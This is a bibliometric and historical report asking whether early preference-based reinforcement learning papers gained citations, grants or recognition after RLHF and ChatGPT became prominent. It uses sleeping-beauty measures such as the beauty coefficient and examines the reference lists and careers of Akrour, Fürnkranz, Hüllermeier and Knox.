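The most extreme case he found was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between types of particle. It received no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski had independently come across the phenomenon Romans described. A colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara, and Polchinski cited it.

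The 2012 article does not fit this pattern. It received 29 citations in its first five calendar years, or 5.8 a year, which is about the rate van Raan required for a paper to count as awake. He excluded self-citations, which OpenAlex includes, but even if half of the 29 were self-citations, the article would have been cited too often to count as asleep.

The 2014 paper comes closer. It received nine citations in 2014–2018, an average of 1.8 a year, which van Raan's definition counts as a less deep sleep. But it received only 14 in the next four years, well short of the 21 needed for an awakening. It also fails the later test used in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019), which requires at most one citation a year during the sleep and at least five a year for the next five years. The paper averaged 3.6 in those five years. Removing self-citations might lower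 its average during the sleep, but it would still fail both tests because its later counts could not rise.

One of the other seven papers might still be a sleeping beauty, but the odds are poor. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (Van Raan, 2015) looked at about 1.16 million papers in engineering and computer science that had averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Only 367 (roughly one in 3,100) averaged at least five a year over the next ten. The precursors probably have better odds, since they are in this report's sample partly because later authors remembered them.

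### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan's thresholds are convenient but arbitrary, since a paper fails with 20 citations after its sleep and passes with 21. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) replaced them with a single number, the beauty coefficient (B), which anyone can calculate from a paper's yearly citation counts.

The calculation starts from a graph of citations by year. It draws a straight line from the paper's first year to its peak year, the year with the most citations. If *c*(0) is the number of citations in the first year, and the peak of *c*(*m*) citations comes *m* years later, the height of the line after *t* years is:

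line(*t*) = *c*(0) + (*c*(*m*) − *c*(0)) × *t* / *m*

The coefficient adds up how far the actual count *c*(*t*) falls below the line in each year, relative to that count:

B = sum, from *t* = 0 to *m*, of (line(*t*) − *c*(*t*)) / max(1, *c*(*t*))

Each year's shortfall is divided by max(1, *c*(*t*)), the larger of 1 and that year's citations, which avoids dividing by zero. This also gives much more weight to years with few citations. A shortfall of six citations adds 6 to the total in a year with one citation, but only 0.6 in a year with ten.

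Suppose three papers each start with no citations and peak at 12 four years later, so the line runs through 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. A paper with no citations until the peak scores 3 + 6 + 9 = 18. One whose citations follow the line scores 0, and one that jumps to 9 after one year and stays there until the peak scores −1. A negative coefficient therefore means that citations came early relative to the peak, not that the paper was unimportant or that its citations fell.

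Ke and colleagues calculated B for about 22.4 million Web of Science papers that had at least one citation, spanning more than a century. A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption in solutions has the highest value, 11,600. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete, has a value of 2,258, and the fifteenth-highest value is 2,184.

Below these extremes, the values decline smoothly, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Earlier researchers had thought it very rare. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate by Glänzel and Garfield of 1.3 papers in every 10,000. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a strict threshold counts only the far end of a continuous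 range.

### Working it out for the two papers

The 2012 article received one citation in its first year and peaked at 14 in 2024, twelve years later. The line between these two points rises by 13/12, or about 1.08 citations, each year.

| Year | Citations | Height of line | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2013 | 9 | 2.08 | −0.77 |
| 2014 | 6 | 3.17 | −0.47 |
| 2015 | 6 | 4.25 | −0.29 |
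| 2016 | 7 | 5.33 | −0.24 |
| 2017 | 5 | 6.42 | +0.28 |
| 2018 | 13 | 7.50 | −0.42 |
| 2019 | 11 | 8.58 | −0.22 |
| 2020 | 11 | 9.67 | −0.12 |
| 2021 | 12 | 10.75 | −0.10 |
| 2022 | 7 | 11.83 | +0.69 |
| 2023 | 7 | 12.92 | +0.85 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14.00 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −0.82 before rounding. The article's citations were above the line in eight of the eleven years between its first year and its peak, most clearly in 2013. The shortfall in 2022 and 2023 offset more than half of the earlier excess.

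The 2014 paper received one citation in 2014 and peaked at five in 2020, so the line rises by two-thirds of a citation a year. The years 2015 to 2019 add 0.67, 0.17, −0.25, 2.67 and 0.44, which makes B about 3.7. Most of that comes from 2018, when the paper received one citation and the line was at 3.67.

A coefficient of 3.7 is very low by the standards of Ke and colleagues. About two-thirds of the papers they studied had a positive coefficient, but a paper needed at least 33 to be in the top 1% and 318 to be in the top 1,000. When they randomly reshuffled the citations in a collection of physics papers, without letting any paper be cited before it was published, they still got coefficients of up to 30.

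Negative values are less common, at about 6.6% of the Web of Science papers, but they are common among highly cited ones. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* (Miura, Asatani and Sakata, 2021) calculated B for about 3.7 million papers in the top 5% for citations, adjusted for field and year, and 29% of those papers had a negative B.

Van Raan called papers "classics" if they are well cited soon after publication and their citations then grow considerably for a very long time. The 2012 article was well cited early, but its citations did not grow much, so "steadily cited" is probably a better description.

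The articles' recent publication doesn't explain their low scores. If a 2012 paper had received no citations until 2024 and then the same 14 that year, its coefficient would be 77, above the 72.83 cut-off Miura and colleagues used to select sleeping beauties from their highly cited papers. Their cut-off is also a choice. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2020) points out that the coefficient needs no thresholds, but anyone listing sleeping beauties still has to choose a cut-off.

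### Why the values are unstable

With counts this small, one or two citations can change the size or sign of B. If the 2012 article had received 12 citations in 2024 instead of 14, its peak would still be the 13 citations it received in 2018, and B would be +0.82 instead of −0.82. One more citation in 2018 would halve B for the 2014 paper, to about 1.9. Starting that paper's series in 2013, to include the citation dated before its publication, would raise B to 5.2. The conclusion holds in each case because all of these values are close to zero on a scale that reaches 11,600, which also means that their sign matters little.

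A consistently low count is less of a problem. If another database found twice as many citations to the 2012 article in every year, B would stay the same, because each gap and its divisor would both double. Miura and colleagues describe this as a general property of the coefficient, but it doesn't hold when a paper has a year with no citations, because the divisor for that year stays at 1. Neither of the two early papers has such a year before its peak.

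Uneven coverage could still change the shape of the series. *SciSciNet*, an open dataset for research on science, provides the coefficient for about 52.7 million journal articles but counts only citations between journal articles. A *SciSciNet* value for the 2012 article would leave out citations in NeurIPS papers and preprints, and might well differ from −0.82.

The coefficient also excludes citations after the peak year. The 2014 paper's citations peaked in 2020, so its coefficient of 3.7 doesn't reflect any effect of ChatGPT.

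A later, higher peak would move the whole line and so change the calculation for every earlier year. If the 2012 article received 10 citations in each of 2026 and 2027 and then 30 in 2028, B would rise to about 10.6. With 100 citations in 2028 instead, B would be about 68, still just below Miura and colleagues' cut-off. The article's early citations are permanent and make it very hard for it ever to become a sleeping beauty by this measure.

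### The awakening year

Ke and colleagues also proposed a way to date the awakening. They measure the perpendicular distance from each point on the citation graph to the line and choose the year with the greatest distance. For a paper that receives no citations and then suddenly receives many, this is the last year before the jump. The method would give a sensible answer in Romans's case.

For the 2012 article, the formula gives 2013 as the awakening year, when citations were far above the line. An awakening that early makes no sense because the paper had not gone through a period of neglect. If we considered only the years below the line, the formula would give 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. Since 2023 was the second of two slow years before the 2024 peak, that result would not confirm ChatGPT's influence.

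The 2014 paper's awakening year is 2018, when it received one citation, down from four in 2017. This date is no more reliable, because if the missing count for 2025 were six, the awakening year would move to 2022, though B would still be about 3.7. Ke and colleagues recommend the method for papers that receive very few citations for years and then suddenly receive many, and neither of these papers followed that pattern.

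### Looking for the prince

The paper that wakes a sleeping beauty by drawing attention to it is called the prince. Polchinski's paper was the prince for Romans's paper. Defining the prince as the first paper to cite the sleeping beauty after its years of neglect works only if the sleeping beauty had almost no citations during those years. Miura and colleagues note that search engines now make obscure papers easy to find, so an early citation may have no effect on anyone else.

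They defined the prince by co-citation, which occurs when a third paper cites two papers together. The prince is the paper most often co-cited with the sleeping beauty, among those that cite the sleeping beauty and appeared within five years before or after the awakening year.

Many awakenings have no single cause. In his 2015 study, van Raan found that several papers often start citing a sleeping beauty at about the same time because its subject has become topical. He could trace a prince for some sleeping beauties, including a 1994 paper by John McDonald on dark matter. A 2001 paper by Burgess and colleagues started its awakening, and McDonald then contributed by citing his own paper and reposting it as a preprint in 2007.

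Strictly speaking, the 2012 article can't have a "prince" (a later paper that brings attention to a neglected one), because it never went through a long period with few citations. But something may have caused its citations to jump in 2018, so it is still reasonable to ask which candidate fits best.

ChatGPT fits worst. It is a product, so it can't cite papers, and its nearest equivalent, the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, came four years after the jump.

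It is harder to choose between the two candidates from 2017. The paper by Christiano and colleagues fits the timing better, because many papers published in 2018 were already finished or under review when the survey by Wirth and colleagues appeared in December 2017. But the survey is closer to the subject and would lead a reader directly to the 2012 article. Johannes Fürnkranz co-wrote the survey and the article, so the survey's citation of the article is a self-citation, much like McDonald's efforts on behalf of his own paper.

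Co-citation could help to decide between them. Someone could count how many of the 13 works that cited the article in 2018 also cite Christiano and colleagues, and how many also cite the survey, but no one seems to have published such a count. It would probably favour Christiano and colleagues, but partly because almost anyone who wrote about learning from preferences after 2017 had reason to cite their paper, however they found the older one.

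The 2014 paper is less help, because its small rise in 2019 and 2020 would fit either candidate, or neither.

Miura and colleagues' definition also requires a prince to cite the paper it wakes. Christiano and colleagues' paper therefore can't have been the prince for any early paper missing from its reference list, however many readers it brought to the subject.

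## Did the papers that built RLHF cite the precursors?

Christiano and colleagues cited six of the nine precursors in 2017, but the four main papers that later applied RLHF to language models cited none of them. A Stanford paper from 2023 cited one. A newcomer who learned about RLHF from the language-model papers could easily have found the 2017 paper, but would have had to read its reference list to find most of the early work.

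### The reference lists

The first three language-model papers came from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a particular style and to summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions in March 2022. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had used it to train a chat assistant.

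Six months after ChatGPT's release, the Stanford paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

| Paper | Sample papers cited | Cites the 2017 paper? | Cites Bradley and Terry (1952)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Six: Knox and Stone (2009), Akrour (2011 and 2012), Wilson (2012), Fürnkranz (2012), Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) | – | Yes |
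| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None | Yes | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | None | Yes | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | None | Yes | No |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | None | No | No |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | One: Busa-Fekete (2014) | Yes | Yes |

None of the six teams cited the 2008 TAMER paper or the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues did cite the later TAMER paper and the longer article that grew out of Cheng's, so these omissions matter little in their case. The only separate method in the sample that they didn't cite is the evolutionary search by Busa-Fekete and colleagues.

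### What Christiano and colleagues borrowed

In their related-work section, Christiano and colleagues cite ten papers from "a long line of work" on learning from human ratings or rankings. Four of these are in the sample: both Akrour papers, Wilson's and the workshop survey. In the next sentence, they cite the 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues for the general problem of learning from preferences. They cite TAMER later, among experiments with real human trainers.

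Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and a 2014 sequel by the same group. In those papers, the reward was a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen in advance. For a kitchen robot, the features might be its speed and its distance from the counter. If no feature described the water, the robot could not learn that people dislike spills. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks, which can learn the relevant features from the robot's observations. The earlier group had worked on small problems, including continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while the simulated robots in the 2017 paper had dozens.

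Neural networks also need more data. The Akrour group's method compared whole runs, but the 2017 team showed people clips of one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments, using less than ten times as much human time.

Christiano and colleagues adopted Wilson and colleagues' method of asking people to compare two clips, but did not require both clips to start from the same state, because it is often impractical to reset a complex system to a chosen state. The drawback is that one clip may look better only because the robot started closer to the goal.

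The 2017 team also changed what the algorithm learned from the answers. Wilson and colleagues had used their estimate of the expert's intended policy directly, without reinforcement learning. The 2017 team doubted that this would work on complex tasks or with real people.

Their experiments suggest that some of the borrowed ideas were important. When they replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, the agents learned much less from the same number of comparisons. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, rather than throughout training like the precursors, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

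APRIL's main addition was a rule for choosing the next question by how much the answer is likely to be worth. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cited this as a better rule than its own but left it to future work. It instead trained several reward networks and asked about the clips on which they disagreed most, which on some tasks worked worse than choosing clips at random.

### Why the language-model papers left the precursors out

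Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge "a long history of work" on learning rewards from people, but the three papers they cite in that sentence date from 2017 and 2018, so it doesn't direct readers to the earlier work. They do cite older work on other subjects, including a 2008 paper on active learning (choosing the most useful examples to label). APRIL had addressed much the same question for preferences.

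Stiennon and colleagues instead trace their reward model to learning to rank, a field that includes methods for ordering search results, and they cite research on it from as early as 1989. They mention the 2017 paper only as part of a related line of work on agents in simulated environments. The link to learning to rank is reasonable, since a search engine that learns from clicks also has to turn people's choices into scores. The PbRL papers were therefore not the only possible source of the idea.

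Ouyang and colleagues say that RLHF was "originally developed" for simple simulated robots and Atari games, citing the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up. That is fair if RLHF means combining deep neural networks with human comparisons, but not if it means training an agent on a reward learned from people, which Knox and Stone had done with Tetris in 2008. Many readers will miss the distinction and assume that RLHF began in 2017.

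Bai and colleagues do not cite even the 2017 paper. Their related-work section starts with InstructGPT and LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, and nothing in their reference list is older than 2014. A reader could follow citations from their paper to any of the three OpenAI language-model papers, then to Christiano and colleagues, and then to APRIL.

Ignorance of the early work is unlikely to explain these omissions. The 2017 paper had six authors, and each of the four language-model papers shared at least two of them. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote three each, Tom Brown two and Jan Leike one. Some members of every team therefore knew the early work, or had at least co-authored a paper that discussed it in detail.

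More likely, the teams cited the work closest to their own. By 2019 that included research on translation, dialogue and summarisation, and little of what distinguished the early methods, such as hand-chosen features, remained. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both include versions of the Bradley–Terry formula without citing Bradley and Terry, who were hardly rivals. The Anthropic paper also leaves out the 2017 work of Brown and Amodei, two of its own co-authors.

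### How the credit builds up in the middle

The omissions, which may have been innocent, affect who gets cited later. When Ouyang and colleagues first mention RLHF, they cite the 2017 paper and the one by Stiennon and colleagues. An author who needs a reference for RLHF can quickly copy those two, but to find the precursors they have to open the 2017 paper and choose among more than a dozen older works.

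Suppose 300 authors learn about RLHF from the InstructGPT paper and copy its reference to the 2017 paper. One in ten opens the 2017 paper, and one in five of those cites one of the six precursors it lists. The 2017 paper gains 300 citations, while each precursor gains an average of one. These proportions are invented, but almost any realistic ones would give a lopsided result, because some readers drop out at every step.

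Christiano and colleagues lead not only because of copying but also because they showed that the approach worked with deep networks and real people, and the language-model teams built on that result. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues say they followed the 2017 paper in asking people to choose between outputs. However, three of the four language-model papers share authors with the 2017 paper and cite it, so the earliest citations in this line of work were self-citations.

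If being on the 2017 reference list brings a paper readers, citations to the listed papers should have grown faster than citations to those left off. Yearly counts are available for two precursors, which allows a rough test. Citations to the 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues, which is on the list, jumped in 2018. Citations to the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, which was left off, fell that year.

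Most of the contrast disappears over a longer period. In 2018–2022, the 2014 paper averaged 50% more citations per year than before, compared with 64% more for the 2012 article. The 2014 paper has so few citations that the remaining difference means very little.

The 2017 paper could eventually lose credit in the same way. Bai and colleagues cite the three OpenAI language-model papers but not the work those papers built on. If later authors do the same, they will usually start their citations with InstructGPT and skip the 2017 paper along with its precursors.

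### Two university papers, before and after ChatGPT

Academic researchers might be expected to know the older literature better than company teams do. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and published a set of standard tests for PbRL a year before ChatGPT. Although they used the older name for the field, their introduction illustrates it with the 2017 paper, its 2018 follow-up and PEBBLE, a newer algorithm that improved on the 2017 method. (An introduction covers less than a full reference list, so *B-Pref* is not in the table above.)

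Lee and colleagues tested the 2017 method and PEBBLE with simulated teachers that had human failings. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another gave most weight to the end of a clip. Both algorithms often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers. Their introduction contrasts these teachers with the perfect ones in the three papers from 2017 onwards. Wilson and colleagues had already drawn simulated answers from a probability model in 2012, but they did not vary the teacher's failings systematically.

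A benchmark can also shape later reference lists, because anyone who uses it will probably compare a new algorithm with the ones its creators tested. Users of *B-Pref* would therefore cite the 2017 paper and PEBBLE, but they have no such reason to cite a precursor.

Rafailov and colleagues wrote mainly for people who train language models, yet they include a short discussion of PbRL. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), replaces the reward model with a score calculated from the language model itself:

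score = β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the original model)

β controls how close the new model must stay to the original. The full expression also has a term that is the same for every answer to a given question. This term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores.

Suppose β is 1 and the original model gives answers A and B a probability of 2% each. If training raises A to 4% and lowers B to 1%, their scores are 0.69 and −0.69, and the formula predicts that a person will prefer A 80% of the time. Training adjusts the language model directly so that these predictions fit the choices people made.

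In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues cite the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues twice, once to explain what PbRL is and once as an example of a method that first estimates a reward and then optimises it. The second description is inaccurate, because Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared the runs of candidate policies directly and never estimated a reward. The only precursor in the DPO paper's references had therefore already avoided the step that DPO was designed to remove. Wilson and colleagues, whom the DPO paper does not cite, had also derived a policy from preferences without reinforcement learning. Neither method looks much like DPO mathematically, and neither would be practical for a model with billions of parameters.

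The DPO paper's reference to Busa-Fekete and colleagues may be one of the four citations that OpenAlex records for their paper in 2023. It could be retroactive, added when the team looked for precursors of a method they already knew from elsewhere. But Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the DPO paper, was working on how robots can learn rewards well before ChatGPT, and Christiano and colleagues cite two of her papers from 2016 and 2017. Her group could easily have known the PbRL literature already. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both of those papers as well as *B-Pref*, so the two university teams had close links, and the difference between their citations may reflect little more than personal choice.

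## Did the authors and their groups gain funding, posts or influence?

Some authors have gained funding, though it is hard to show that ChatGPT was the reason. Eyke Hüllermeier has a new German grant for research on RLHF, Brad Knox co-leads a philanthropically funded AI safety initiative, and Riad Akrour has returned to preference-based reinforcement learning with a French grant. Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth seem to have moved on to other subjects. Little is known about the remaining authors' later grants, and no retrospective prize is known for any of the nine papers.

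### What would show that ChatGPT helped

A researcher who finished a doctorate in 2014 would normally have a better job ten years later even without ChatGPT, so a promotion or a grant alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped their career.

A grant can be attributed to the interest that followed ChatGPT only if the timing fits. Grants often take a year or more to get from first draft to starting date, so a project that began in early 2023 was probably planned before ChatGPT came out. The link would be more plausible if the applicant had cited RLHF or language models as a reason for the work. But applicants tend to mention whatever is topical, and the funder might have paid for the same project under an older name.

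The best evidence would come from comparing the early authors with similar colleagues. Suppose the early authors' research income averaged €60,000 a year before ChatGPT and €100,000 afterwards. If the average for colleagues of the same age and rank in other parts of machine learning rose from €60,000 to €90,000, most of the increase came from general growth in funding, and only €10,000 could be due to ChatGPT.

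That comparison would show whether working on human feedback helped researchers gain funding, posts or influence. To find out whether starting early helped, we would have to compare the same authors with people who took up RLHF only after it became famous. Nobody seems to have made either comparison.

### Akrour's return to PbRL

Akrour's career is the best documented. He received his doctorate in Paris in October 2014 under Michèle Sebag and Marc Schoenauer. His thesis was on preference-based reinforcement learning. In April 2015 he joined a robotics group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where he co-wrote the 2017 survey but otherwise worked mostly on different problems. His profile on the group's website (*Riad Akrour*, TU Darmstadt) lists four other key papers from those years, two on improving policies and two on optimisation.

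In 2022, after more than six years in Darmstadt and six months in Finland, Akrour became a permanent researcher at the Lille centre of Inria, France's national institute for computing research. ChatGPT was only released at the end of November that year, so it almost certainly did not influence his appointment.

He then obtained a grant to work on preferences again. The French national research agency (ANR) is paying 292,376 euros over 48 months from February 2024. Akrour's *Neuro-Incremental Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes the goal as an agent that can help manage a farm through a growing season and adapt to what each farmer wants, without a specialist to write the reward. A research engineer joined the project in May 2024 and a doctoral student in October.

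ANR lists the project under its 2023 programme but does not give the application date, so Akrour may have had the idea before ChatGPT's release. He mentions neither ChatGPT nor RLHF in his summary. Reviewers may well have been more receptive to a proposal about human preferences in 2023 than in 2021, but there is no record of what they thought.

Akrour (2024) treated PbRL and RLHF as two names for the same thing in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk he gave two years after ChatGPT's release. He added that people mostly use the name RLHF for training language models, a topic he then left aside. He grouped his own 2014 work with the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, as methods that learn a reward and then apply reinforcement learning, and the 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues with DPO, as methods that skip learning a reward.

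His main complaint was that current methods based on deep networks need too much feedback. They require more than 500 answers from people, he said, orders of magnitude more than older methods that chose their questions carefully. Several contractors shared the answering in the 2017 experiments, but that doesn't help when the goal is to learn what one particular person wants, such as a farmer, who is unlikely to make 500 comparisons of simulated harvests.

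The grant therefore pays for work on much the same problem as APRIL, how to learn from very few answers. OpenAI could largely avoid that problem by hiring contractors. ChatGPT's fame may have helped Akrour get the money, but the project's purpose is rather different from ChatGPT's.

He has also kept the older name. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026), a paper for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, presents a new PbRL method. It trains a varied population of agents instead of one, so that people can more easily tell apart the behaviours they are shown. In the paper's experiments, this made learning more robust when evaluators confused similar runs.

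Sebag's and Schoenauer's later posts and grants have not been checked. They matter because a senior researcher can gain from a subject's popularity in ways that a junior colleague's record doesn't show, such as getting funding for several doctoral students.

### German grants before and after ChatGPT

The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, was paying for PbRL a decade before ChatGPT. In April 2012, Fürnkranz in Darmstadt and Hüllermeier, then in Marburg, began a three-year project, announced in *New DFG Project "Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback"*. They planned to replace numerical rewards with preferences between states and actions. In their project description, TU Darmstadt Knowledge Engineering Group's *Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback*, they use the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" and propose case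 studies in game playing and medicine.

Two more grants followed, one of them to Fürnkranz for a planning project, the DFG's *Preference-based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, in which a program explores possible sequences of moves and compares them instead of scoring each one. The DFG dates the project from 2015 to 2021, but the TU Darmstadt Knowledge Engineering Group's *Projects* dates it from November 2016 to 2019. The DFG's dates may include the approval and an extension.

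The other grant, the DFG's *Online Preference Learning with Bandit Algorithms*, ran from 2017 to 2022 and funded research on repeated choices where the learner finds out only which of two options is better. Róbert Busa-Fekete, first author of the 2014 precursor, was the original applicant, and Hüllermeier took over in March 2017.

These researchers had DFG funding for preference learning in every year from 2012 to 2022, which makes it harder to describe the early work as neglected before ChatGPT. This funding record also sets a high baseline for judging later gains, because one more grant after 2022 would only continue the pattern.

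Fürnkranz does not appear to have gained funding for preference-based work after ChatGPT. He left for Linz in Austria, and his Darmstadt group dissolved at the end of 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT. His entry in the DFG's database, *Professor Dr. Johannes Fürnkranz*, lists only completed projects, though his move may explain that, since the DFG mainly funds research in Germany. He also leads an Austrian project, which JKU, his university in Linz, dates from October 2025 to September 2026, but it is about extracting readable rules from fitted formulas and has no obvious connection to preferences.

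Wirth left the subject earlier. He defended his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, on 21 June 2017, the same month Christiano and colleagues posted their paper. He later joined Continental, a German car-parts manufacturer. According to the bibliographic profile *Christian Wirth*, his papers from 2022 and 2023 include work on autonomous driving and on the uncertainty of neural networks. The closest to his thesis is a 2022 preprint on learning a utility function, but the profile shows no return to PbRL.

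Hüllermeier, now at LMU Munich, made the clearest gain. RWTH Aachen's library record of the grant, *Vertrauenswürdiges optimierendes Lernen aus menschlichem Feedback* (2026), names him as coordinator of the DFG project *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which began in 2026. The project description cites the success of language models such as GPT as evidence of the potential of learning from human feedback, and the spread of chatbots as a source of the risks to be reduced. The project aims to measure how uncertain a learned reward is, make the system's behaviour easier to explain, and handle preferences that change over time.

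The grant's date and wording are consistent with ChatGPT having had an effect. However, Hüllermeier's earlier DFG projects on preferences started in 2012 and 2017, so a new one in 2026 doesn't suggest that he is getting grants more often. He might have applied for something similar anyway and called it PbRL. By then he had also co-written the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, which would have strengthened anyone's application on RLHF. The DFG's database doesn't list amounts, so we can't tell whether the new grant is larger than the old ones.

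### Knox and the funding of AI safety

Knox's recent career is fairly consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, but it began to change before the release, and he was well regarded long before then. The honours listed in his university profile, UT Austin's *Brad Knox*, all date from 2018 or earlier. They include a national fellowship for his doctoral studies, a best student paper prize in 2010 and the computer science department's dissertation award in 2013.

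He did postdoctoral research at MIT and then worked in industry. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no papers by him in 2017 or 2019. By 2020 he was working on human feedback again, and that year he co-wrote a paper on learning from people's facial expressions and other unintended reactions. In 2021 he and his colleagues criticised the rewards that researchers use for self-driving cars. One of these rewards ranked staying safely parked below a policy that crashed 4,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, they posted a paper on how people form preferences.

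His output did grow afterwards. The bibliography has two entries a year for him in 2020–2022, four in 2023, and eight in both 2024 and 2025. It lists preprints and their published versions separately, so there are fewer distinct studies than entries, but the increase is clear. His co-authors since 2023 include Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the DPO paper, so he now works directly with people who develop methods for language models.

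In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Brad Knox says that his dissertation pioneered RLHF. The claim is reasonable if RLHF includes ratings as well as comparisons. He also co-wrote a 2011 paper called "Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car". But ChatGPT's training used rankings of whole answers, which is closer to the work of Akrour's group and of Wilson and colleagues.

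The dates of Knox's moves are less clear. He writes that he left industry for academia specifically to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. In the same profile, he also says he returned as co-leader of a laboratory to work on self-driving cars, and then became interested in what drivers want. These may be two separate moves. If he returned to academia in 2023, that would be fairly good evidence that ChatGPT affected his career, but a return in 2020 would be evidence against it.

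Knox later received a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Wolman (2025) in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research*. The grant supports research on the beliefs, values and decisions of artificial agents, and a two-year initiative that brings academics together with AI safety researchers outside universities. The university announced the award in November 2025 and named Knox as one of three co-leaders, according to UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes*.

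Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Coefficient Giving, lists an undated gift of $885,000 over two years for AI safety research at the university under Knox and Christian Tarsney. This is probably the same money as the announced funding, because the length, university and purpose match, but Tarsney is not one of the three co-leaders in the announcement. The match is unconfirmed, but adding the two amounts would probably count the same money twice.

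Knox is also a mentor in MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. In *Brad Knox*, MATS introduces him with his early work on learning from people, so the old papers seem to help his standing there. The grant descriptions mention AI safety but not RLHF. Concern about AI risks grew for many reasons after 2022, and ChatGPT may have helped Knox mainly by making AI safety better known.

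The records of Peter Stone, his former supervisor and co-author, have not been searched for similar grants, nor have those of the Oregon group behind the 2012 NeurIPS paper. Alan Fern is a professor and associate head of research in his school, according to Oregon State University's *Alan Fern*, but nothing connects that position to his work on preferences. The later career of the paper's first author, Wilson, is unknown.

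### Were the early authors favoured over others?

The table covers the four researchers whose grants are best documented.

| Researcher | Known grants before ChatGPT | Known grants since | Purpose of the later grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour | None found | €292,376 for 2024–2028 | Farm decisions suited to each farmer |
| Fürnkranz | DFG projects on preferences from 2012 and 2015 | None found on preferences | – |
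| Hüllermeier | DFG projects on preferences from 2012 and 2017 | DFG project from 2026, amount not published | Making RLHF trustworthy |
| Knox | US fellowship, 2008–2011 | Probably $885,000 over two years, announced in 2025 | AI safety research |

Three of the four have new money for related work, but so do researchers who wrote none of the nine precursors. Good Ventures also lists $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at Knox's own university, to study AI safety. That is $550,000 a year, compared with about $442,500 for Knox and Tarsney. The same funder recommended $775,000 for a Berkeley laboratory in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*.

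Public funders have backed newcomers as well. OpenGrants, a site that copies official award records, lists a $659,317 award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to Yu Wang of the University of Florida to study human feedback in systems that combine software with physical machines. Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts has an NSF grant to find out what people's preferences mean. In his project summary, copied by AI Analytics, he places RLHF at the core of many of the most successful approaches to alignment.

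In 2026, Serena Booth of Brown University received an NSF award for outstanding junior faculty to study how people tell machines what they want and how a machine can infer the intention behind imperfect instructions, according to Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives an NSF CAREER Award for Inferring AI Specifications* (2026).

It therefore seems likely that funders were paying for the subject, and that an early paper was at most a modest advantage. However, these examples are not a proper control group, because they were found through the grants they had won, and nobody has counted the researchers who applied for money to study RLHF and were refused. Niekum and Booth have also written several papers with Knox, so his work may have helped them win grants that don't appear in his own funding record.

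The early authors are also a biased sample. Wirth went into industry, where research budgets seldom appear in public databases, and Wilson's later career is unknown. People who stay in universities and keep winning grants leave much better records, so the visible cases probably make the whole group look more successful than it was.

### Prizes

No test-of-time or classic-paper award is known for any of the nine precursors, but only one list has been checked so far. It belongs to AAAI, a large AI association whose annual Classic Paper award goes to work from an earlier edition of its own conference. None of the precursors appeared at that conference, so none was eligible. The conferences that published them would be better places to look, especially ECML PKDD in Europe, which published both Akrour papers and the one by Cheng and colleagues.

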